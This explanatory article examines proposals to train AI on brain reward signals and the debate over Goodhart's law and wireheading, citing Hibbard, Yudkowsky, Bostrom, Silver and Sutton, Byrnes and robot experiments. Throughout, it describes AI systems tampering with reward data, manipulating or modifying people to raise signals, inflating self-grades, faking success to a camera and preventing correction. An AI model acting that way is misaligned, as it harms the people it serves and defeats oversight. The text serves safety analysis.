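# AI trained on human brain reward signals: Goodhart's law and wireheading

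## What does it mean to train an AI on a person's brain signals?

Reinforcement learning from neural feedback (RLNF) is a proposed way of training AI systems that replaces the ratings used today with measurements of a person's brain activity. A sensor records how someone's brain responds as they watch or use the system, and the training process treats the recording as a score. A neural reward signal is any measurement of brain or bodily activity that developers interpret as approval, pleasure or disapproval and use to score an AI's behavior.

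Critics object that a system trained to raise this signal will learn to raise it by whatever means work, whether or not the person ends up better off. No one has yet trained a powerful AI this way. Experiments so far have involved simulated robots, simple games and similar tasks, so arguments on both sides rely heavily on analogy.

A tutor program could teach fractions to a ten-year-old who wears a light headband. The program's reward would be the delight that the headband registers. Nobody sells such a program, though laboratories have built rough versions of its parts.

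### From ratings to brain signals

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a cycle in which the program observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward, and updates its policy (its rule for picking actions) to get more reward over time. For the tutor, the state might be the pupil's last few answers, and the actions might include explaining, setting a problem, giving a hint or telling a joke. At first, the tutor picks actions more or less at random. Only the reward distinguishes good actions from bad ones, so whoever chooses the reward largely determines what the program learns.

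For many tasks, nobody can write that reward down as a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from people instead. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT reused, needed about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for this final training. Lambert calls the resulting reward "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what people actually want.

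RLNF keeps this machinery and changes where the score comes from. To give a rating, which is explicit feedback, the pupil has to stop, think and press a button, while a brain response is implicit and arrives whether or not the pupil does anything. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) argue that explicit feedback tires people, can be shallow, and shuts some users out. Earlier researchers had tried gaze, gestures and facial expressions as implicit signals, but those still require a person who can move. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a purely theoretical paper, Donoso (2026) goes further and argues that brain recordings may hold information about what people value that never reaches their ratings.

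### Once around the loop

Suppose the tutor comes to a question about eighths and, instead of a worksheet, shows a pizza that slices itself to music. The pupil laughs. Over the next few seconds, blood flow changes at the front of the pupil's brain, and the headband records the change. A decoder, a model that estimates a mental state from recorded brain activity, turns the recording into a number, say 0.8 on a scale of delight from 0 to 1. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that in similar situations the tutor is slightly more likely to show the musical pizza and slightly less likely to show the worksheet. This cycle repeats thousands of times.

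In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this loop with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place a block. They used brain recordings from an existing dataset instead of recording a person live.

The decoder turns a measurement of brain activity into a judgment, which it learns to make from labeled examples. In the 2025 study, Santaniello and colleagues had 25 volunteers watch or steer a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird while a headband recorded their brain activity. The labels reflected how well the agent on the screen was doing and did not come from the volunteers. For the finest-grained labels, the researchers compared the agent's moves with those of ten near-optimal players. From windows of roughly five to seven seconds, the decoders learned to tell good play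 from bad with an average F1 score of 67%, and to sort play into three grades with an average of 46%. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds; 100% is perfect.) In the later robot paper, Santaniello and colleagues concede that labels of this kind may not reflect what the participant thought.

A tutor's decoder would have that weakness and another. Its makers must decide which parts of a recording count as delight, then assume that delight goes along with learning fractions.

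RLNF requires training a model on a decoder's output. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a decoder that estimates how satisfied a user is with a generated image, which is close to what the tutor needs. But the system uses the estimate to steer an image generator while it runs, not to train it.

Donoso's proposal shows how the signal could enter the training of a large language model. The objective takes the usual RLHF formula and adds one term. For a request x and a reply y, training would maximize the average of

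r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the ordinary reward model, built from people's stated preferences, and B is a single number derived from signals in brain regions involved in valuing things. The last term penalizes drift. It grows as the model being trained, π, makes replies much more likely than the starting model, π_ref, did. The weights α and β set how much the brain signal and the penalty count. When α is zero, this is plain RLHF.

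B can come from a sensor or from a model that predicts what the sensor would have shown. Donoso needs the second option because training has to score a great many replies that no one has read in a scanner. An encoding model predicts the brain activity that a given image, sound or text will cause. With a good one, the tutor could practice on a simulated pupil for millions of rounds without a child present. That would raise the optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for whatever scores highest. The search could then also find and exploit the simulated pupil's mistakes.

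### What the sensors detect

Jain, Raveendran and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians, cover the main ways of recording from the brain:

- EEG (electroencephalography) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the brain's electrical activity. It is fast, cheap and portable, but it can locate a source only to within a few centimeters, and eye movements contaminate it.
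- fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy), the headband in the Tufts experiments, shines near-infrared light through the skull and measures how much comes back, which depends on how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It reaches only the outer few centimeters of the brain.
- fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) also tracks blood oxygen, through the different magnetic properties of hemoglobin with and without it. It sees deep structures, but the person has to lie still in a scanner, and the response peaks three to six seconds after the neural activity behind it.
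- Implanted electrodes record electrical activity from inside the skull, in some cases from a single neuron, with a signal roughly 100 times cleaner relative to noise than scalp EEG. They require surgery.

An EEG pattern that comes up often in this field is the error-related potential, a brief dip in voltage within half a second of a mistake. It appears when people watch a machine make a mistake as well as when they make one themselves. The tutor would use it as a crude signal that something was wrong.

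Donoso would add bodily measures, including heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity. *Wearables in ADHD* explains that a chest strap picks up the heart's electrical signals, while a smartwatch uses light to measure the pulse at the wrist. A device can measure how sweat changes the skin's conductivity by passing a small current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* treats this measurement as a proxy for activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion. Reading facial expressions requires only a camera and software, but *A real-world dataset of group emotion experiences based on physiological data* points out that it depends on the person showing the emotion outwardly.

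These instruments measure voltage, oxygen, sweat or the shape of a mouth, and the decoder infers delight from those measurements. Other causes can produce the same readings. The emotion-recognition paper *GLSTNet* notes that heart and skin signals also vary with breathing and physical activity, and that habit and deliberate masking affect facial expressions. A wristband may therefore give similar readings for a pupil who has just been running and one who is excited by a lesson.

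### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and wireheading

An imprecise signal can still be useful. Teachers, for example, benefit from reading their students' faces. But critics expect problems to start when a program selects behavior for its effect on the signal.

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone makes it the target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early agenda for the field, illustrates it with a cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions the amount of bleach a robot gets through is a fair guide to how much it has cleaned. Reward it for using bleach, and it may pour the bleach down the drain. In the same way delight may be a fair guide to a lesson's quality as long as nobody is selecting lessons for delight. (Why the link breaks, and how fast, is partly a mathematical question.)

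Reward hacking means scoring highly on the measured reward while failing at what the reward was meant to promote. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also cite a stricter definition, under which optimizing the measured reward must lower performance on the true goal. A tutor that entertains a pupil but teaches nothing is reward hacking under the first definition, but to meet the stricter one it must leave the pupil worse at fractions than they would otherwise have been.

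This can happen even when humans give the score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a case in which people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and people scored it highly.

Wireheading means raising a reward signal by acting on whatever produces or measures it. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send current through electrodes in their brains. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) classes it as a kind of reward hacking that interferes with the measurement itself. Usage varies, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "reward tampering",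 which it divides into interference with the program that computes the reward, with the information going into that program, and with the human feedback that shapes it.

The tutor could wirehead in two very different ways. The first is to tamper with the equipment. For example, it might overwrite the file where the headband's readings arrive so that every reading becomes 1.0, which would be false if the pupil were bored. Africa and Ting produced a simple version of this by letting small language models grade their own work and using those grades as the reward. On a summarizing task, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B soon received a reward of about 0.95 out of 1, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Its accuracy reached about 0.20 when an outside score set the reward.

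The tutor could also leave the equipment alone and manipulate the pupil. Suppose it learns that a burst of confetti every forty seconds, with a near miss just beforehand, raises the reading to 0.95. The headband is working properly and the reading is accurate, in that the pupil's brain really is in the state the decoder associates with delight. Engineers can encrypt a file or secure a sensor, but they can't shut the tutor out of the pupil's brain, because the brain produces the signal and the tutor's job is to influence it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* singled out cases with a human in the reward loop as particularly concerning, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm the person to get its reward. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes the same incentive as one to "hack" the human.

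Acting on the brain can't by itself be the fault, though, because good lessons do that too. It matters how an action changes the reading. In Africa and Ting's formal model, a task-focused action changes the reading only by changing the real state of affairs, while a wireheading action changes it directly. A clear explanation delights the pupil by changing what they understand, while confetti delights them without changing it. Plenty of real teaching does some of each, as the musical pizza probably does, so the line will often be blurry in practice even where the extremes are obvious.

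### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the objection to RLNF comes down to four premises:

1. The signal differs from the person's good. A pupil can be delighted and learn nothing, or frown for twenty minutes and finally grasp common denominators.
2. The AI has actions that raise the signal without the good. The tutor controls jokes, sounds, praise, suspense and the difficulty of the next question.
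3. Training finds those actions.
4. The person does not notice or correct it in time.

If all four premises hold, training on the signal produces a system that drives up the signal while neglecting the person. The argument needs all four, and any of them could fail in a particular design. For example, if the tutor can only reorder thirty exercises that a teacher has already approved, the second premise looks weak because the tutor can do little except teach.

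The third premise depends on how long and how widely the program searches. Africa and Ting prove that if one manipulative action is always available and always earns the maximum reward, while honest work always earns less, then the policy with the highest reward manipulates every time. Real training can stop well short of that policy or settle on a mixture of manipulation and honest work. In the same experiments, Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the sums right. A tutor that learns from a few hundred noisy headband readings might never discover the confetti, but one that has practiced for months on a simulated pupil very likely would.

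As for the fourth, people do catch crude failures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that advertising systems with obviously broken feedback loops are usually caught in testing, or replaced when results are poor, at the cost of some revenue. A written test every Friday would expose the confetti tutor within weeks. But somebody has to think of giving the test, usually after a complaint. This pupil has no complaints, and will tell a parent who asks that the lessons are fun, because the program has been selecting for the state in which children don't complain.

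## Who proposed this, and who objected?

The proposal predates the headbands. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested building machines whose basic motive would be human happiness, which they would read from people's faces. People argued about the idea for more than a decade, mostly on mailing lists and personal web pages, and raised most of the objections that critics now make to RLNF. The debate ended with Hibbard publishing a note on what was wrong with his proposal.

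### Hibbard's proposal

In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) pointed out that laws are ambiguous, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. Hibbard worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in them. Any machine that learns needs something to reinforce some behaviors and discourage others, and Hibbard wanted to build safety into that mechanism.

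Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more powerful machine as its source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The powerful machine would also learn to predict future happiness and treat its predictions as reward, so that it could work toward more than immediate happiness. Hibbard was open to adding measures of health and wealth.

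Today the recognizer would be called a reward model, or a decoder that works from outside the skull. If a headband that reads brain signals replaced the camera, the plan would be close to RLNF.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine built to maximize average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. His model was a mother who values each of her children. He also thought it very dangerous to give the machine any interests of its own.

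### Drugs, mannequins and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, attacked the plan on a mailing list in May 2003, and Hibbard (2003) quotes the attack in a reply on the same list. Yudkowsky said that "euphoride", his name for a euphoria drug, would satisfy the machine's goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He added that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins.

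Hibbard answered that this described a stupid machine. He defined intelligence as having a model of the world and using it to predict the long-term effects of one's actions. An intelligent machine, he argued, would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, enough food, freedom and meaningful work, and that loneliness and drug addiction make them unhappy. He gave the example of babies, who at first love their mothers for warmth and milk but later form a much richer attachment. Hibbard said that he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

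This deals with a short-sighted machine, but much less clearly with a far-sighted one. A good model of the world predicts that friends and decent work make people smile, but also what a drug would do to their faces. The machine will pick whichever outcome it predicts will score higher. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound, so he doesn't consider the doll.

His stronger counterargument was that Yudkowsky's objection works against any value that engineers tie to something a machine can observe. Without observable values, engineers are left with goals so vague that a designer can read anything into them. Anyone who rejects brain signals as a reward faces the same challenge, because ratings, exam results and written principles are observable stand-ins too.

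The dispute resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that this scenario is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to take over the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face, which even the simple neural networks of the time could learn to do.

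In his later essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty lies in the examples and would remain however clever the machine became. He retold a possibly apocryphal story about a US Army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained a network on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it sorted 100 new photos perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The tank photos had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

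Labeled examples always fit more than one way of classifying the remaining cases. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. A few million labeled photographs would still fit an astronomical number of those divisions, including some that count a molecular smiley face as a smile. People reject the molecule instantly because they know what the category is for. Yudkowsky remarked that the same people might well say the Mona Lisa is smiling if they were classifying paintings, although she is only paint.

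Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. Under the 2001 plan, however, its reward depends on a hard-wired recognizer that simpler machines learned earlier. The superintelligence could know that a molecule isn't a person and still receive reward for making more of them. Hibbard's best answer was that nobody would hard-wire a crude recognizer. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build recognition better than any human's, and he later wanted the machine to keep relearning it from people. That would help, provided the recognizer improves at least as fast as the machine's ability to find things that fool it.

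### What perfect recognition leaves unsolved

Yudkowsky then assumed, for the sake of argument, a perfect recognizer that accepts exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He argued that while the machine is weak, it pleases people because it has no other way to get smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into a permanent smile.

The objections about mannequins and molecular smiley faces depend on the recognizer mistaking an object for a happy person, so better recognition would answer them. But even an accurate recognizer would count the drug and the wired smile as successes, because the drugged person is a real person who may really feel euphoric, and the wired face is a real face with a smile on it.

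Hibbard's remaining option was to change what the machine recognizes. In June 2006 he described a scenario that fixed most of the earlier flaws. The machine would read emotions as accurately as any human, give more weight to misery than to joy, and count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it could never gain by killing someone miserable. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, replied that the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that the target should be long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He argued that most people wouldn't judge a life with a permanently active pleasure center to be satisfying. They look for love, physical activity, meaningful work and curious conversation, and a machine that shared their judgment would look for the same things.

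Powell wasn't persuaded, arguing that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead, and that it would still pursue only what makes people happy, whereas Powell cared about what people say they want. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, because it is a large part of how they express their emotions.

This is the strongest form of Hibbard's position, but it doesn't transfer easily to RLNF. Hibbard's recognizer observes a person's whole life from the outside, so it would give a low score to someone lying motionless in bliss, while a decoder that reads pleasure from the brain would give the same person the highest score. Donoso's formula, which also counts stated preferences, falls somewhere between the two.

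Six years later, Hibbard (2012) wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that the machine would maximize its reward by modifying people so that it could satisfy them more easily. Even this version has that flaw, and would have it if the machine recognized long-term satisfaction perfectly and satisfaction were the right target. The machine could improve the lives of people who are hard to satisfy, or it could turn them into people who need less, and the second may well be easier. The recognizer would correctly classify them as satisfied either way.

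Hibbard credited the general point to the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and said that his newer paper replaced the old idea. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken, and now also moot, because he had identified the real error himself.

### Bostrom's electrodes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought examples like these to a much wider audience. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn that wish into a function for the AI to maximize. Bostrom calls the danger perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that the AI does what its makers asked, but the easiest way to do it is destructive and one they never foresaw.

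An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts Bostrom's example of a programmer who keeps revising an AI's instructions. The AI is first told to make people smile, and it paralyzes their faces into smiles. When the programmer forbids interference with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmer then asks it to make people happy instead, and it implants electrodes in their pleasure centers and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop".

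In the last round of Bostrom's example, the AI's goal is happiness itself rather than a sign of it such as a smile. Whether the bliss loop counts as happiness depends on what happiness is, and a programmer who thinks it doesn't must find a way to specify a goal that excludes it. An AI trained with RLNF would need less ingenuity to reach the same outcome, because developers would already be rewarding it for activity in brain regions like the ones Bostrom's AI stimulates.

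Bostrom's AI is extraordinarily capable, though, and nobody gets a second try at correcting it. A tutoring program can't perform brain surgery and can only choose what to put on the screen. Bostrom's example is therefore better evidence about what would earn the most reward than about what a near-term system would do.

### AE Studio and the "invitation for wireheading"

RLNF appeared under that name in December 2023, in the post *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* (AE Studio, 2023). AE Studio, a software consultancy that then had about 150 people, had spent years putting its profits into brain-computer interfaces, and it hoped RLNF would make AI safer. The post listed RLNF fourth among ten lines of safety research that the company thought others were overlooking.

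The company hoped that brain signals would be more efficient, more faithful and tailored to each person, and so would improve the models that predict reward or make new kinds possible. It said the better signal would have to be worth the cost of collecting it from the brain. It presented all ten ideas as first guesses, without plans for carrying them out.

It backed long shots partly because of simple probability. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of proving crucial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%.

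Roman Leventov, who also writes about AI safety, objected in a comment under the post that this way of choosing projects ignores the chance that each approach could make matters worse, even disastrously, rather than merely fail. He counted RLNF among the risky ones, saying that it "sounds like a direct invitation for wireheading to me". He didn't explain why, but a good part of the argument was already in the post's caveats, which included the risk that brain-computer interfaces could give AI systems information useful for manipulating people, including facts about their thinking that they don't know themselves.

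AE Studio replied that it was very sympathetic to the worry but still thought the approach promising, because neural signals carry information that people don't put into words and that could help a system understand what a person intends. It conceded that the same information could be used to "better trick the human evaluator as well". It said that current methods already have this problem to a lesser extent and that future ones will have to account for it.

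The strongest part of that defense is the comparison with current methods, since human raters are already easy to flatter and mislead. A brain signal could make this problem better or worse. A signal that registers unease the pupil can't put into words would expose some tricks that get past a rating, but a detailed record of what produces delight would make new tricks easier to find. AE Studio didn't say how to get the first effect without the second. According to the post itself, a research agenda needs a convincing plan for avoiding such risks and isn't viable if they can't be avoided.

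The two sides also disagreed about how much it mattered who built the interfaces. AE Studio argued that a company whose profits didn't depend on the technology would develop it more safely than a tech giant. Leventov thought most of the risk would come from the wider economy once fast, clean connections between brains and computers existed, whoever built them.

### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

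In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) make a much broader case for rewarding AI with measurements. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that AI trained on human data is reaching a limit. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a system trained on their ratings can't discover a strategy that is better than the raters realize.

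Their remedy is the grounded reward, which comes from what actually happens. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who has eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who has read the recipe and guessed whether it's any good. A health assistant might get its reward from resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. They list many other possible signals, including likes, hunger, pleasure and pain.

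Most of these aren't neural reward signals. Resting heart rate, for example, is used here to measure fitness, not approval. But pleasure and pain would qualify if a sensor measured them, and the cake argument is probably the best one for RLNF. A rater reading a lesson plan has to guess what effect the lesson will have, whereas a brain response to the lesson is one of its effects.

Silver and Sutton don't want an agent to pursue one signal forever. In the simplest version of their scheme, the reward is a weighted sum,

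R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where each s is a measurement, such as steps taken or hours slept, and each w sets how much it counts. The user's goal determines the first choice of weights. The agent then works to raise R, while a second process adjusts the weights according to how satisfied the user says they are. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization. (They allow for a neural network in place of the sum.)

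Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in having a second process adjust the agent's reward. If the agent starts doing harm, they argue, the process detects that people are worried or distressed and changes the reward before the harm gets far. People manage one another in much the same way, setting targets and revising them when somebody games the system. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

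### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes works full-time on the safety of reinforcement learning agents. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton about where AI is heading, but objects that their plan gives a powerful agent a strong reason to take control of the measurements that determine its reward.

An AI told to improve a user's fitness, as measured by steps on a wearable tracker, can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. It can also force the user to exercise endlessly under threat of death. If its reward also includes signals of human happiness and distress, as Silver had suggested on a podcast, it can force or modify people to produce more happiness signals and fewer distress signals. This last possibility is very close to the error Hibbard had admitted in 2012.

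Byrnes is also unconvinced that adjusting the weights would help. If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every possible weighting of a hundred measurements, then a clever method of choosing among those weightings is no use. He calls the space of weightings "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

One could answer that several signals together are harder to cheat than any one alone. Endless forced exercise would raise the step count, but it would ruin the user's sleep and their reported satisfaction. Byrnes responds that the agent would then manipulate the satisfaction report. Silver and Sutton's correction process depends on the user reporting honestly, and nothing in their scheme prevents the agent from tampering with that report.

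Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by switching off one that misbehaves and changing its reward. He expects this to stay effective and profitable until agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. So the disagreement is partly about timing, because Silver and Sutton's loop works if people always notice the harm while they can still change the reward.

Byrnes also rejects the hope that an agent that understands people will come to care about them. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them want to help him. Hibbard had relied on a rich model of human life to produce concern for human lives, but on Byrnes's account it would only improve the agent's predictions.

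Even so, Byrnes doesn't claim that an agent must end up chasing its reward signal. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they foresee that taking it would make them want it, and they judge that outcome by the values they have now. A trained agent might likewise come to value something that usually came just before its reward, such as a pupil's laughter, and not care about the headband's reading. Byrnes thinks this makes an agent's goals harder to predict, and sees no reason to expect them to be kinder.

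He makes a much milder argument about today's language models, which get most of their behavior from imitating human writing. When one of them seems kind, he thinks people can largely take that at face value. Donoso's version of RLNF should keep some of the protection that imitation gives, as long as its penalty on drift is strong, but an agent that learned everything from reward would have none. Silver has since founded a laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns entirely from its own experience. Its investors Huang and Lin say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pre-training.

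## How do current systems use brain signals?

Researchers have built systems that steer simulated robot arms, redraw pictures or choose music, all much more modest than Byrnes's agent with its paint shaker. A system comes closer to the case critics fear when the AI has more ways to raise the signal and searches harder for them. In several experiments the AI could do very little to raise the signal, because it trained on brain recordings from people who had watched a different robot.

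### Decoders without an agent

In a 2025 fNIRS study at Tufts University with 25 volunteers, Santaniello and colleagues built decoders but did not train an agent. The decoders' F1 scores averaged 67% when classifying play into two grades and 46% when classifying it into three, compared with 50% and 33% for guessing.

Training on other recordings from the same people also helped the decoders. When the researchers tested them on someone new, the scores fell to between 44% and 54% for two grades, depending on the task, and to between 26% and 33% for three, which is about as good as guessing and sometimes worse. Training on about a fifth of the new person's data raised the two-grade scores to between 52% and 57%. Decoders built for one person did much better on that person (79% and 75%) but failed on everyone else. A tutor using this technology would need calibration for each pupil, and its rewards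 would be close to random until then.

*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) earlier reported higher scores from the same experiment, about 77% for two grades and 72% for three with a simple neural network, but the later figures are a better guide.

It isn't clear that the decoders were detecting a judgment. To make the robot arm fail, the researchers either sent it smoothly to the wrong place or added random jolts to its joints, which made it drop or throw the block. A person's brain may respond to a sudden jolt even if the person forms no opinion of the robot. If so, an agent trained on the decoder's output could improve its score by moving smoothly to the wrong place. Attention was also a problem, since volunteers described watching the lunar lander and Flappy Bird as "boring".

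A reader's opinion of a sentence seems even harder to decode. For *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* (2025), researchers at Brandenburg University of Technology in Germany recorded EEG from 13 people as they read statements one word at a time, with the last word always settling the meaning. Some statements were about simple facts, such as what to call a baby cat. Others took a side on immigration, racism, gender equality or gay rights, and the researchers had chosen volunteers whose views on those subjects they knew.

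Their decoders distinguished false statements from true ones with 66% accuracy, and morally charged words from neutral ones with 78%. The charged words always came last, after a short pause, while the neutral ones came from the middle of sentences, so some of the 78% accuracy may reflect word position. When classifying whether the reader agreed or disagreed, the decoders performed at chance level overall and reliably beat chance for only one or two of the 13 people.

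Such a signal shows that a statement matters to the reader, but not whether the reader agrees with it. A chatbot trained on it would therefore get as much reward for outraging readers as for telling them something they believe.

### Training robots on recorded reactions

In 2026 the Tufts group used its decoder's output to help train the simulated robot arm. Using recordings from 21 people, Santaniello and colleagues tried adding the brain signal to three parts of the learning process: the reward, the estimates of how much future reward each move would bring (Q-values), and the priorities that determine which past moves the robot learns from most.

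When the decoder sorts moves into classes, the adjustment works like this. If x is the original reward, Q-value or priority, the robot uses

(x + c · μ) · β

instead. Here c is the decoder's confidence in its verdict, μ is the typical value of x for moves in the class that the decoder has chosen, and β sets the overall strength.

Changing the reward, which is what RLNF does in its simplest form, made little or no difference. Changing the Q-values helped most, and changing the priorities helped a little. To check that the improvement came from the decoder, the researchers randomly flipped some of its outputs, and the improvement shrank as they flipped more. The signal helped only early in training, and adding it made no difference once the robot was succeeding in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

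The robot could not have gamed this signal, because each recording came from a move that a volunteer had already watched or made, and nothing the robot did later could change it. It's also debatable how much human judgment reached the robot, since the decoder's labels came from the quality of the play. Its output was in effect a noisy copy of a score the researchers already had.

Researchers have used error-related potentials in this way for longer. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues had five people watch a program play three simple grid games. The program moved every 1.5 seconds, and each volunteer spent less than 15 minutes on each game. A decoder trained to recognize error signals in one game also worked in another. The researchers turned the reactions into an extra reward function, which made the program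 learn 2.25 times as fast. In the main version of their method, people reacted to sample games before training began, so the program learned from a model of their reactions rather than from live ones.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested a harder task, in which a simulated arm had to carry a red can to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The EEG came from 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier experiment. The decoder estimated the probability p that a person had seen a mistake, and the arm received a reward of 1 − p, in addition to rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm trained with only the success rewards and collision penalties never succeeded in that phase, and one that engineers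 also rewarded for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54% of attempts.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same EEG dataset to find out how much the brain signal should count. This time the brain-based reward was 0.5 − p, so a probable mistake gave the arm a negative reward, and they multiplied it by a weight α.

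| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The drop in success at the bottom of the table looks more like Goodhart's law than anything else in these studies. Giving the signal a small weight helped, but a large weight left the arm worse at the task than no signal at all. Kim and colleagues suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the noise in the EEG and makes the arm overcautious, which would fit the low number of collisions. But the arm may instead have learned to avoid looking wrong by attempting less. If it was gaming the decoder in this way, the decoder's output should have risen during training while success fell. Seeing that output would help to settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it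 separately. The pattern could also be partly luck, since the success rates had standard deviations of about 0.4 between runs. In the earlier experiment, the heaviest weight, 0.7, worked best.

For both experiments, the researchers describe streaming the old recordings in time with the simulation, but not how they matched a person's reaction to one robot with the movements of another. If playback didn't depend on what the simulated arm did, the arm couldn't game the signal, but it couldn't learn anything useful from it either. The improvement from 0% to 39% suggests there was some matching.

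An AI trained on error signals from a live viewer would get the same reward for hiding a mistake as for avoiding one, because a mistake that the viewer doesn't notice produces no error-related potential. The simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera would also have scored well on this measure.

### Wrong goal or wrong method

An error-related potential shows that something looked wrong, but not what. In September 2026 KAIST, a South Korean university, announced Neural Value Alignment, a system designed to identify what looked wrong, which it developed with Microsoft Research Asia.

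KAIST gives the example of someone who picks up a cup. A robot can't tell from this whether the person wants to drink or to hand the cup to somebody else. Even if it guesses correctly that the person is thirsty, it might fetch a bottle when they wanted the cup. A plain error signal would be the same whether the robot had misjudged the person's goal or fetched the wrong object.

The researchers recorded EEG while people watched an AI perform tasks, and trained a decoder to distinguish two kinds of surprise. They found signs of a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected, when the AI had the wrong goal. A state prediction error appeared when the AI had the right goal but pursued it in an unexpected way. If the decoder detects a reward prediction error, the AI re-estimates what the person wants. If it detects a state prediction error,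 the AI keeps the goal and changes its approach.

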